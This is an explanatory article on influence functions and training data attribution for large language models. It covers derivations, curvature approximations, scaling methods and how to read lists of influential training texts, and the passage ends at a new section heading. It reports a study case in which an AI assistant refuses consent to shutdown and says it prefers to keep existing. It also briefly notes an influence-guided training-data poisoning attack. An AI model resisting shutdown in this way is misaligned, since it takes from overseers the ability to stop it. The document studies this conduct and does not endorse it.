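# Influence functions and training data attribution alongside mechanistic interpretability

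## What an influence function measures

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a trained model would change if one training example carried slightly more weight. Influence functions are among the most widely studied tools for training data attribution, which tries to estimate how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a model. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the internal parts of the network that compute the behaviour. A neural network learns by repeated small adjustments to its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a network's designers choose the training procedure but not what the network ends up learning.

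*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied the technique to large language models at the AI company Anthropic. In one test case, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses and says it would prefer to go on existing and learning. A reader cannot tell from the reply alone whether the model spliced together passages from its training set, imitated characters in stories, or combined stored knowledge in some more creative way. Explaining the reply means finding out which parts of the network produce it and which training texts led the model to give it.

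Mechanistic interpretability works from the bottom up, starting with a model's internal parts. Its early successes include the discovery of induction heads, components that continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it earlier in the text. Grosse and colleagues valued such results but noted that most came from small, simplified networks, and that tracing a refusal to be shut down through many billions of parameters would be far harder. They proposed also working from the top down, starting with a behaviour of a large model and asking which training texts made it more likely. If the highest-scoring texts are near-copies of the model's reply, the model is probably reciting; if they share only the reply's theme, it has probably learned something more abstract. In *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), Anthropic hoped that the two approaches would eventually "meet in the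 middle".

The difference in scale has narrowed since then. Barez and colleagues recount that by mid-2024, researchers could extract interpretable features from models with billions of parameters. Both kinds of evidence are still needed, and interpretability researchers now argue this too. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) starts from the observation that describing a mechanism doesn't show which training data caused it to emerge.

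### From a counterfactual to a formula

An influence function estimates how a model would differ if its training set held one more copy of a certain text. Retraining the model once for every candidate text would require far too much computation, so influence functions use a derivative to estimate the change.

Write θ for the model's parameters, z for a training example, and L(z, θ) for the loss, a number that is large when the model predicts z badly. Training on N examples looks for the parameters θ* that make the average loss as small as possible. Now add the example z with an adjustable weight ε. The best parameters become a function of that weight, the response function:

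θ*(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At ε = 0 this is the original model. Setting ε = 1/N adds one copy of z, and ε = −1/N removes one. At a minimum the slope of the whole expression is zero in every direction. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H · (dθ*/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

and solving for the derivative, then multiplying by the weight 1/N, gives the influence formula:

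parameter change ≈ −(1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The gradient ∇L(z, θ*) gives the slope of the loss on z for each parameter. It points in the direction that makes the model worse at predicting z, and the minus sign reverses it. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves around the trained parameters. Multiplying by its inverse H⁻¹ makes z's effect on the parameters small where the loss curves steeply and large where it is nearly flat, because the rest of the data constrains the parameters more tightly where the curvature is high.

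A change in billions of parameters means little to a reader, so analysts pick a measured quantity f. For a language model f is usually the log-probability of the completion given the prompt; prompt and completion together make up the query. The chain rule then gives

change in f ≈ −(1/N) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

where ∇f lists how f responds to each parameter and the superscript ᵀ marks a dot product. The result is one number per training text. A positive number means that an extra copy of the text should make the completion more likely.

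The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a model with a single parameter, θ. Suppose the training set is 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the loss on each number z is ½(θ − z)². The average loss is smallest at the mean, so θ* = 3. The gradient of the loss on one number is θ − z, which changes at rate 1 as θ changes, so H = 1. If the number 8 is added, its gradient at θ* is 3 − 8 = −5, and the formula gives a change of −(1/4) × 1 × (−5) = 1.25, for an estimate of 4.25. Refitting on all five numbers gives exactly 4.0. The formula overshoots because it holds the gradient for 8 at −5, when that gradient actually shrinks towards zero as θ moves towards 8.

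Suppose the measured quantity is f = −½(θ − 5)², which peaks at θ = 5. Its slope at θ = 3 is 2, so the predicted gain is 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. The actual gain is 1.5, as f rises from −2 to −0.5. The prediction exceeds even the largest possible gain, 2, because the formula uses the slope at θ = 3 throughout, while the actual slope falls as θ approaches 5. Such errors shrink quickly as the dataset grows. With 4,000 numbers averaging 3, rather than four numbers, the predicted shift in θ is 0.00125 and the true shift is 0.0012497.

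### From regression to neural networks

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method into deep learning. Koh and Liang took the derivative from robust statistics. Dennis Cook and others had used it in the 1970s and 1980s to find which observations a fitted regression depended on, and the related infinitesimal jackknife dates from 1972. Those studies were tiny by later standards, with 24 observations and ten parameters in one case. Koh and Liang's own contribution was a way to estimate the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient by iteration, without building H.

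They checked the estimates against leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting one example, training again and recording the change. For a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), they chose a test image that the model misclassified and deleted each of the 500 training images with the largest scores in turn. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. This was an easy case because logistic regression satisfies the assumptions of the derivation. They then tried a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not fully converged. The correlation was 0.86, but they tested only the 100 most influential images and started each retraining run from the trained weights instead of from scratch.

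They also used the scores to compare models, attack them and find mislabelled data. Two classifiers that both recognised a photograph of a fish relied on different training images, and for one of them some of the most helpful images showed dogs. An imperceptible change to a single training image, chosen using influence, flipped the prediction on 335 of 591 test images. When 10% of a spam filter's training labels were deliberately reversed, checking the emails with the highest influence first repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest loss.

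Koh and Liang's hospital example is the most relevant to the comparison with model internals. They removed 20 children from a set of patient records, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted to hospital. The model trained on these records misjudged many children in the test set. Reading its learned weights did not expose the problem, since 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a child. Influence scores exposed it by ranking each of the four children as 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

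### Where the derivation fails

The derivation assumes that the training loss has one minimum, that training reached it, and that the loss curves upwards there in every direction. Deep networks usually violate all three assumptions. They often have more parameters than the data can determine, so many settings fit equally well, and H has no inverse because the loss is flat in the directions between them. Developers also stop training early, to save money or avoid overfitting, so the slope is not zero, though the derivation assumes it is. Away from a minimum, some curvatures can be negative. In the toy example, a curvature of −1 would change the estimated shift from +1.25 to −1.25, meaning that adding an 8 would push the fitted value away from 8.

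Analysts usually fix this by replacing H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian G, which ignores the curvature of the network's mapping from parameters to outputs and so never has negative eigenvalues under standard losses. They then apply damping, which adds a small positive number λ to every eigenvalue and gives the matrix a stable inverse. The formula now yields a number for any network, but whether that number still predicts anything about retraining has to be tested empirically.

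*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining and found that they often agreed poorly. On a very small network, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97 when the network was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On MNIST, for the test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 for a small convolutional network and 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. Accuracy also varied with the choice of test image, and estimates were much worse for low-scoring training images than for those at the top of the ranking.

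On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations for two test images stayed below 0.15. But the measured changes in loss used to check the influence estimates were themselves in doubt. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes over the full data, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of removing one image.

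### A different question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, took the mismatch apart. They set up a series of intermediate training objectives between retraining from scratch and the influence estimate, and measured what each step contributed:

- The warm-start gap separates retraining from a fresh initialisation from retraining that begins at the trained weights, since the two can end in different minima.
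- The proximity gap comes from damping, which acts as a penalty on moving away from the current parameters.
- The non-convergence gap appears when training stopped early. Further training then moves the parameters whether or not anyone deletes an example.
- Linearisation error is the overshoot of the toy example, a straight line standing in for a curve.
- Solver error comes from computing the inverse only approximately.

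Across image classifiers, regressions, an autoencoder and a two-layer language model, the three gaps outweighed the two errors. Bae and colleagues concluded that the estimates were mostly accurate, but accurate about something other than retraining. They named that something the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. With θˢ for the parameters at which training actually stopped, it is

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σ D(new output, old output) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

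D is a Bregman divergence, which here measures how far the model's output on each training example has drifted from its output at θˢ. The last term penalises distance from the old parameters. The PBRF therefore describes how the model would shift to accommodate z while staying close to its present outputs and parameters. At ε = 0, the optimum is θˢ by construction, even if training was unfinished. The derivation is therefore valid again, and the derivative is −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ), where I is the identity matrix. This is the damped formula that was already in use. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore treats it as the exact influence on a different object rather than a poor approximation to the old one.

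Suppose the fitting in the toy example had stopped early, at θ = 2. Adding the 8 and fitting to completion gives 4.0, a shift of 2, but half of that shift would have happened without the 8, because finishing the fit on the original four numbers gives 3. With negligible damping, the PBRF moves from 2 to 3.2, a shift of 1.2, none of which comes from finishing the original fit. The formula's estimate is 1.5.

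Bae and colleagues deleted random training images from MNIST, one at a time, and correlated the estimated change in test loss with three reference values:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

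The experiment used only twenty deletions per network, so the individual values are rough, but the last column is very different from the other two.

Someone who asks where a behaviour came from usually wants to know what the model would be like had it never seen certain texts, but the PBRF describes a small adjustment to a model that already exists. Bae and colleagues reply that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, never needed exact retraining. That is a fair reply for cleaning a dataset, but less reassuring for tracing the history of a behaviour. Grosse and colleagues adopted the PBRF as their target for models of up to 52 billion parameters, using a compact approximation to G called EK-FAC. They expected the PBRF to miss the formation of complex circuits and wholesale reorganisations of a model's representations. For example, a text that helped an induction head to form early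 in training could score near zero at the end, when the head is in place and one more copy of the text would change nothing. Grosse and colleagues tested how well their estimates matched the PBRF, but left open how well the PBRF matches the training phenomena they wanted to understand.

### The same data, a different model

Leave-one-out retraining is itself a noisy standard. Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data yield different models. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) compared leave-one-out scores between runs differing only in random initialisation and found average correlations below 0.05. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) trained many copies of small image classifiers and tested, for each pair of training and test images,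 whether the effect of deleting the training image stood out from the noise. With 500 training images from the CIFAR-10 dataset and varying initialisations, the average p-value was 0.69, far above any usual significance threshold. Stable effects were rare, and Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attribution only for the pairs that show them.

Averaging over many runs would help, but according to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), the number of models needed grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many models.

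In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat a training run as a random draw from a distribution of models determined by the dataset. They define an example's influence as the change in that whole distribution when the example is removed. In one small regression, for instance, deleting a certain data point barely changed the mean prediction but made predictions vary far more between runs. *f-INE* (2025) similarly defines influence by how easily a statistical test can distinguish the distributions with and without the example.

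This view changes how to read the earlier failures. Mlodozeniec and colleagues write, "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy." They argue that a weak correlation with single retraining runs should be expected when one example has a tiny effect and the runs vary a great deal. They also derive influence functions without assuming a unique minimum. Under their conditions, the sensitivity of the final parameters to one example, followed step by step through training, converges to the influence formula plus a component along the flat directions of the loss. On a small regression task, the two sets of predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. The proof still requires training to settle into a minimum, which large language models generally do not do, so for them the PBRF remains the safer description of what a score means.

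A retraining test changes the training data and trains the model again to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Deleting a single text is a poor way to run this test, because the effect may be smaller than the variation between training runs. Basu and colleagues suggested removing a group of examples instead, which makes the effect more likely to exceed that variation. However, Bae and colleagues found that the formula's linearisation error rose sharply as they removed a larger share of the data.

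## How to compute influence for a large language model

Nobody can evaluate the influence formula directly for a large language model. With 52 billion parameters, G would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, and the search also needs the gradient of every candidate training text. Grosse and colleagues reduced both costs. Up to a constant factor, their score for a training text z is

score = −∇f(θˢ)ᵀ (Ĝ + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ)

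where Ĝ is EK-FAC, a compact stand-in for G. The analyst chooses f, fits Ĝ once, applies its damped inverse to the query's gradient, and takes the dot product of the result with the gradient of each candidate text.

### Choosing the query

The analyst first picks a prompt and a completion, and uses the completion's log-probability as f. If the prompt is "The first President of the United States was" and the completion is "George Washington", only the completion's tokens count toward f. This step takes very little compute, one forward and one backward pass through the model, but all later steps depend on it. A reply of several sentences has a single log-probability, so a training text can score high by making any part of the reply more likely.

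*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) scores each training text by the difference between its influence on a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", and its influence on a near-identical wrong one, "The boy hurt herself". This largely cancels influence that comes only from boys or injuries, which both sentences share.

Some behaviours have no fixed wording. For these, *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), lets the user build a query from several sampled replies. A second language model grades how strongly each reply shows the behaviour, and the library weights the replies' gradients by those grades.

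### Fitting the curvature

Earlier work avoided building the curvature matrix. LiSSA, the iterative solver that Koh and Liang used, starts from a gradient v and repeats the step

new r = v + (I − α(G + λI)) × old r

where α is a scaling constant. In a single direction with damped curvature 0.5, and with v and α both equal to 1, the values run 1, 1.5, 1.75 and on towards 2, which is 1/0.5. If the curvature is 0.001 instead, getting within 1% of the answer takes about 4,600 steps. Each step costs at least as much as a gradient, and every new query needs its own run.

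EK-FAC replaces this with a matrix that takes little compute to invert and can be reused for all later queries. It extends K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse devised in 2015 to speed up training. In a layer of weights, the gradient for the weight from input i to output j is a product aᵢsⱼ, where aᵢ is the activation at input i and sⱼ is the slope of the loss with respect to output j. The entry of G for two weights in the layer is the average product of their gradients, E[aᵢsⱼaₖsₗ]. K-FAC approximates this average as E[aᵢaₖ] × E[sⱼsₗ], as if activations and slopes were independent. These two averages are entries of matrices A and S, respectively. K-FAC also treats the layers as independent, so each has its own A and S.

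A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of G has 10¹² entries. A and S are each 1,000 × 1,000, so together they have two million entries, and inverting them is enough to invert the whole approximate block.

Two details are easy to get wrong in code. The slopes in S must be computed with next tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, because the tokens that actually follow in the text give a different matrix with worse properties. The loss must also be summed over tokens, not averaged.

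EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of A and S but remeasures the curvature along each combined direction. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and a and s are both 2 on half of the examples and both 0 on the rest. The average squared gradient is 8. K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of s² and gets 2 × 2 = 4, while EK-FAC measures 8. The correction matters more in a transformer, the standard language-model architecture, because a text's gradient is a sum over its tokens. Grosse and colleagues fitted A and S as if the tokens were independent, then measured the corrected eigenvalues on the full sums, which captures some of the correlation between tokens.

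For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, the extra memory holds two sets of eigenvectors and one set of eigenvalues, which together take M/P + P/M + 1 times as much space as the layer's weights. That is three times for a square layer and 5.25 times for a layer with P = 4M, a common shape in transformers. For the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues also split A and S into two diagonal blocks each, which halved their storage. On a smaller model, this kind of split lowered accuracy slightly.

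"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" sets the damping in each layer to a tenth of that layer's mean eigenvalue. If the mean is 1, the damped inverse multiplies an average direction by about 0.91 and a completely flat direction, whose eigenvalue is 0, by 10.

The eigenvalue correction in EK-FAC may not be worth its extra pass over the data. On a GPT-2-type model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, Sindlinger and colleagues found a rank correlation of at least 0.97 between K-FAC and EK-FAC scores. The grammatical pattern they were looking for appeared in 55.9% of the top-ten texts with K-FAC and 56.1% with EK-FAC.

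### Searching the training data

Grosse and colleagues apply the damped inverse to the query's gradient, so they do this once per query rather than once per candidate text. Most of the compute then goes to the training gradients. Computing them for an entire pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining, or millions of dollars in 2023, and a naive search would repeat that computation for every query.

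At first, they ranked texts with a variant of BM25, which rewards words shared with the query and gives rare words more weight, and computed influence only for the top 10,000. This filter takes little compute, but it excludes texts that share few of the query's words, even if they share its theme. The filter, rather than the model, may also be the reason two queries turn up different texts. In a talk on the work, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse called the approach "unworkable" because of this bias.

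The alternative is to search unfiltered text and use each training gradient for many queries. This works because a training text's gradient doesn't depend on the query, but the preconditioned gradients of all the queries must fit in memory. Each preconditioned gradient is about as large as the part of the model under study. Grosse and colleagues therefore compressed each layer's gradient matrix to rank 32, which reduces a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix from a million numbers to 64,000. This let about 50 queries share a single pass through the training text.

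They still used the word filter to decide how far to search. They used the distribution of the highest scores to estimate how many unfiltered sequences they would have to scan to find ten as influential as the filter's best ten. The estimate was about 5 million for most queries. They scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens.

It is less clear than it seemed in 2023 how much compression reduces accuracy. Grosse and colleagues compared rank-32 scores with uncompressed ones on their largest model and found negligible error. Sindlinger and colleagues compared rank-32 scores with those from two other ways of applying K-FAC and EK-FAC, and found rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75. Their test used just 16 query pairs per grammatical pattern, and it scored the difference between two nearly identical sentences, where most of the signal cancels and small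 errors may matter more. The top-ten lists did better, trailing the best alternative by at most six percentage points. When batching queries, it is worth scoring a sample of texts both with and without compression before trusting the ranking.

### Splitting a score by layer and token

Because Ĝ has no entries linking different layers, a text's score is a sum of one term per layer. The text's gradient is also a sum over tokens, so each layer's term splits into one term per token, giving a grid of layers by tokens whose cells add up to the score.

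The token-level heat map is easy to misread because it marks the position where the model makes a prediction, one token before the word it predicts. If "George" is the influential word in "President George Washington", the colour falls on "President". A token's gradient also carries information from the rest of the sequence, since its activations depend on earlier tokens and its slopes on later ones. Grosse and colleagues found the token-level breakdown useful for locating influential passages, but learned little from the sign of individual tokens' scores.

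They also estimated what would happen if a token were erased, either as an input or as a word to predict. For the query "Water is composed of", simply splitting the top-ranked text's influence across its tokens highlighted "of", while the erasure estimates gave the most weight to "water" as an input and "hydrogen" as a prediction. All tokens can share the computation, so this takes only a few extra passes per text.

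### How accurate the estimates are

Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the PBRF, the small adjustment to an existing model that the damped formula describes, rather than against retraining. They first used small networks trained on two regression datasets and three image datasets. For each of ten test points, they estimated the influence of 500 random training examples and correlated the estimates with the PBRF, which they computed by optimising its objective to convergence. They then repeated the test on an 810-million-parameter language model with five queries. They could not reach full convergence on this model, so their reference values, taken from a long optimisation run, are approximate.

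On every task, EK-FAC and LiSSA correlated better with the PBRF than a plain dot product of gradients, which ignores curvature. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and took at least an order of magnitude less time, even counting the time to fit the curvature. The speed advantage grows with the number of queries, because LiSSA has to start again for each query.

The top-ranked texts also show the gap between EK-FAC and the dot product. Grosse and colleagues searched 100,000 sequences for influences on the completion "the Consumer Price Index" after the prompt "Inflation is often measured using". A key term from the query appeared in 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 sequences, compared with 10 of the dot product's. The dot product ranked a glossary of used-car damage first. They did not run the PBRF comparison on the 52-billion-parameter model, so relying on its scores means assuming that the agreement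 with the PBRF holds for a model more than sixty times larger.

### What the pipeline leaves out

Grosse and colleagues computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a transformer's parameters. They held the attention weights and embeddings fixed. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* that MLP parameters contributed proportionally more to influence estimates than attention parameters, which supports the shortcut for general use. The shortcut is little help for studying induction heads, which are attention heads, because it leaves out their weights.

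The scores also leave out the effect of fine-tuning. Many of the replies under study came from a fine-tuned assistant, but the scores describe pretrained models, all smaller than the assistant's. They bear on how a model became able to produce a reply during pretraining, but not on why the assistant gave that reply instead of another. Bao and colleagues extended the method by assuming that fine-tuning leaves the parameters close to their pretrained values. Their formula applies two inverse curvatures in turn. The first gives a pretraining text's effect on the pretrained parameters, and the second gives the resulting effect on the fine-tuned ones. This beat the single-stage version on their own fact-tracing benchmark. However, they choose candidate texts by similarity of meaning, which brings back some of the bias of filtering.

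The search also covers only a fraction of the corpus, so finding no near-copy of the reply among the top texts is weak evidence that the corpus contains none.

### Alternatives

Gradient similarity ignores curvature and compares gradients directly. It needs no fitting pass and takes the least compute, but it was the least accurate method in tests by Grosse and colleagues and by Sindlinger and colleagues.

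*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) presents TrackStar, which compresses the gradients of both the queries and the training texts, whereas Grosse and colleagues compressed only the query gradients. TrackStar divides each parameter's gradient by that gradient's typical size, randomly projects the result onto 65,536 numbers, corrects for curvature in the smaller space and rescales the vector to length 1. The curvature estimate also includes gradients from the queries, which reduces the weight of whatever the queries all share, such as the wording of a question template. LoGra, another method from 2024, compresses gradients with an equivalent projection.

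At two bytes per number, projection reduces a gradient of Chang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model from 16 gigabytes to 131 kilobytes. The vectors for all 365 million texts in their corpus take up about 48 terabytes and can be reused for any later query without another pass over the data. Grosse and colleagues had doubted that such projections would work well, because the inverse curvature makes most directions about equally important, so few can be safely discarded.

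SOURCE and MAGIC use information from the training run, not just the final parameters. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each. MAGIC trains the model while saving intermediate states, then works backwards from the query through every update to find the exact derivative with respect to each text's weight.

Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on a small language model, GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They retrained the model 400 times on altered data and measured how well each method's summed scores predicted the outcome for 50 queries. The table also lists the resources each method needs and how many queries it can handle.

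| Method | Rank correlation with retraining | Main cost | Queries served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | not in this test | one gradient per text | thousands, if stored |
| LoGra | not in this test | one projected gradient per text | thousands, if stored |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | one fitting pass, then storage | thousands |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | curvature fit, then a pass per batch | dozens per pass |
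| SOURCE | 0.387 | curvature fit at several checkpoints | few |
| MAGIC | 0.983 | a training run and a backward pass through it | one at a time |

A method can agree with the PBRF and still predict retraining poorly, at least for fine-tuning, as EK-FAC's 0.257 shows. TrackStar's lower figure is expected given its compression. MAGIC scores far higher, but its estimates apply to one particular training run. Bergson can repeat a run with the same random seed and data order while setting the loss on removed texts to zero, which avoids much of the noise that makes ordinary retraining hard to predict.

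MAGIC can also score single tokens. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly from text used as a proxy for hazardous biological knowledge. When they removed the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and retrained the model, its loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

Methods that follow the training run can still be inaccurate if they model the wrong optimiser. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, while developers almost always train with AdamW, which adds momentum and rescales every parameter's step. They measured the effect of leaving an example out of a single update. On GPT-2, accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects from 0.372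 to 0.734 at the highest learning rate tested. On Llama 3.2-1B, the corrected method reached 0.665 at the lowest learning rate but only 0.276 at the highest, because linearisation errors grow with the size of each step and build up over the rest of the run.

Quirke and colleagues advise choosing the method closest to MAGIC that the budget allows, but in practice access often limits the choice. Developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final parameters, so outsiders can use SOURCE or MAGIC only on their own fine-tuning runs. For pretraining data, they can use EK-FAC for a few dozen important queries or TrackStar for thousands.

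Bergson implements both, along with SOURCE and MAGIC. Of two older libraries, Kronfluence specialises in K-FAC and EK-FAC, and dattri covers more methods but at smaller scale. On a single machine with eight A100 processors, Bergson and Kronfluence could each run EK-FAC on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Bergson could run gradient similarity on models of up to 72 billion. Neither can track the expert layers in recent mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks.

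The choice of method changes which texts rank as most influential. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods using the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, agreed moderately with each other, but agreement was low between methods using different kinds.

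### Signs and normalisation

Papers use different conventions for influence scores. Koh and Liang measured the change in test loss when a training text gains weight, so helpful texts have negative scores. Grosse and colleagues measured the change in log-probability instead, so helpful texts have positive scores. Sindlinger and colleagues measured the change in loss when a text is removed, which also gives helpful texts positive scores. "Most influential" can mean the largest positive score or, as Schoenegger and Roth point out, the largest absolute value, which mixes texts that help with texts that hurt. Some papers also leave out the factor 1/N.

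TrackStar rescales gradients to length 1, so its score is a cosine between −1 and 1 and no longer predicts a change in log-probability. This normalisation stops texts with unusually large gradients from topping every list, but it favours short fragments. When Sindlinger and colleagues traced facts in a model trained on Wikipedia, 22% of the top-ranked texts had no finite verb, for example "Buenos Aires, October 23." Omitting normalisation can be worse. Chang and colleagues tested how well TRAK, an older method that omits it, finds sentences that state a given fact. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when a correct text always comes first, was 0.401 with 300 distractors per query and 0.001 against 19.6 million sentences. They attributed this largely to the missing normalisation and to the way TRAK computes its gradients.

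The analyst can quickly check for a reversed sign by scoring the query itself as a training text, counting the loss only on the completion. The gradient of that loss is exactly −∇f, so the query must score as helpful.

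## How to read a list of influential training sequences

Influence scores are changes in log-probability, measured here in nats. A score of 0.1 means that one added copy of the text would multiply the probability of the whole completion by e^0.1, or about 1.105, and a score of 1 means a factor of about 2.7. Grosse and colleagues plotted the highest scores for eight queries on their 52-billion-parameter model, and few exceeded 0.1 and none exceeded 1. The completions carried far more than one nat of information, so the model must have learned to produce them from many texts together.

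A higher score doesn't always mean a better match. One query was a joke reply in which Justin Bieber is prime minister of Canada and makes Nickelback the official government band. For the 810-million-parameter model, a passage about Nickelback's Grammy nomination scored 2.57, enough to make the reply 13 times as likely. For the 52-billion-parameter model, a satire about Brexit scored only 0.096, though it has much more in common with the reply. The size of the scores also depends on the completion's length. To compare queries, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) divides each score by the completion's information content in nats.

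Influence is concentrated in a small fraction of the training sequences, but that fraction can contain many sequences. On a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% carried between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. In a scan of 10 million sequences, 1% is 100,000, so a top-ten list shows very few of the sequences that shaped the reply. The percentages are crude because Grosse and colleagues left out all negative scores, which they suspect understates the concentration.

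### From shared words to shared themes

The clearest pattern in the 2023 results is that the most influential texts for larger models are related to the query by theme, while those for smaller models share its words. For the reply refusing to be shut down, the top 20 texts for the 810-million-parameter model all shared short strings with it, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution, and another was about an Israeli coalition government. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a scene from a novel in which the ship's computer Hal asks its crew why they must leave, and the second described a man close to death in a desert.

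One maths query asked how many hair clips Natalia sold over two months. The small model's most influential training texts included a legal dispute over the clips that secure a lift, even after Grosse and colleagues had skipped five texts that merely repeated words such as "add". The large model's top text solved a trigonometry problem, and its second calculated an average number of friends. Queries about simple facts were an exception, since even the small model's top texts often contained the answer.

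To test whether influence crosses languages, Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English texts for each of two queries and translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English texts had almost no influence on the translations, but this influence grew with model size.

In the largest model, the most abstract matches came from the middle layers. The researchers re-ranked the top 10,000 texts using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. For the completion "the Consumer Price Index", the top texts for the lower and upper thirds contained that phrase. The top text for the middle third discussed trade deficits, personal spending and consumer confidence without using the phrase. Averaged over 50 queries, influence was spread almost evenly across the layers. Scoring only the last layer, as many earlier studies did, would therefore miss much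 of the influence.

This evidence can rule out copying only if the method detects copying when it happens, so Grosse and colleagues ran six famous passages as queries, including the Gettysburg Address and the opening of *Anna Karenina*. The top texts always contained the exact passage. They found no comparable copying in the assistant's ordinary replies, though they could have missed subtler memorisation. The top text for the Tolstoy quotation scored 0.009, against 0.452 for the Gettysburg Address. An exact match can therefore have a low score, perhaps because the model has already seen so many copies that one more adds little.

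### Word order

The most influential training texts for "The first President of the United States was George Washington" nearly always mentioned the office before the name. Grosse and colleagues tested whether this order mattered by writing artificial training texts about an invented fact and scoring them against the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the completion "Zorald Pfaff".

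Rewording a text barely changed its influence as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came last. Removing the name brought the influence close to zero, and changing the meaning reduced it. Putting the name first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", also reduced it sharply. Deleting everything after the name in this reversed version made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" and not from the fact about him.

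Translation showed the same effect. For a query that translated English into Mandarin, most of the top 100 texts put the English first. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the order cut influence by at least a factor of ten, although in the example they print it fell only from 0.116 to 0.030. A text with the Mandarin alone scored 0.020.

Grosse and colleagues suggest this happens because a transformer handles the words it has read and the words it predicts in different layers. It processes "The first President of the United States was" from the lower layers upwards, and works out the details of the next words in the upper layers. If a training text starts with "George Washington", the lower layers represent the name, and the upper layers learn to predict the office. Layers do not share weights, so training on this text doesn't teach the upper layers to produce the name. They caution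 that full training might still generalise across word orders in ways that influence estimates miss.

Experiments with actual training suggest that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", as Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse*. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes their test, which fine-tuned models on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the prompt gave the description, the right name was no more likely than random words. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They found that also training on reversed text, with names kept intact, helps to fix it.

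The training objective matters too. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which was trained with a different objective from Llama's, reached about 80% accuracy on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. These results support the prediction that Grosse and colleagues drew from influence scores, but they don't test the explanation about layers.

### Imitation or planning

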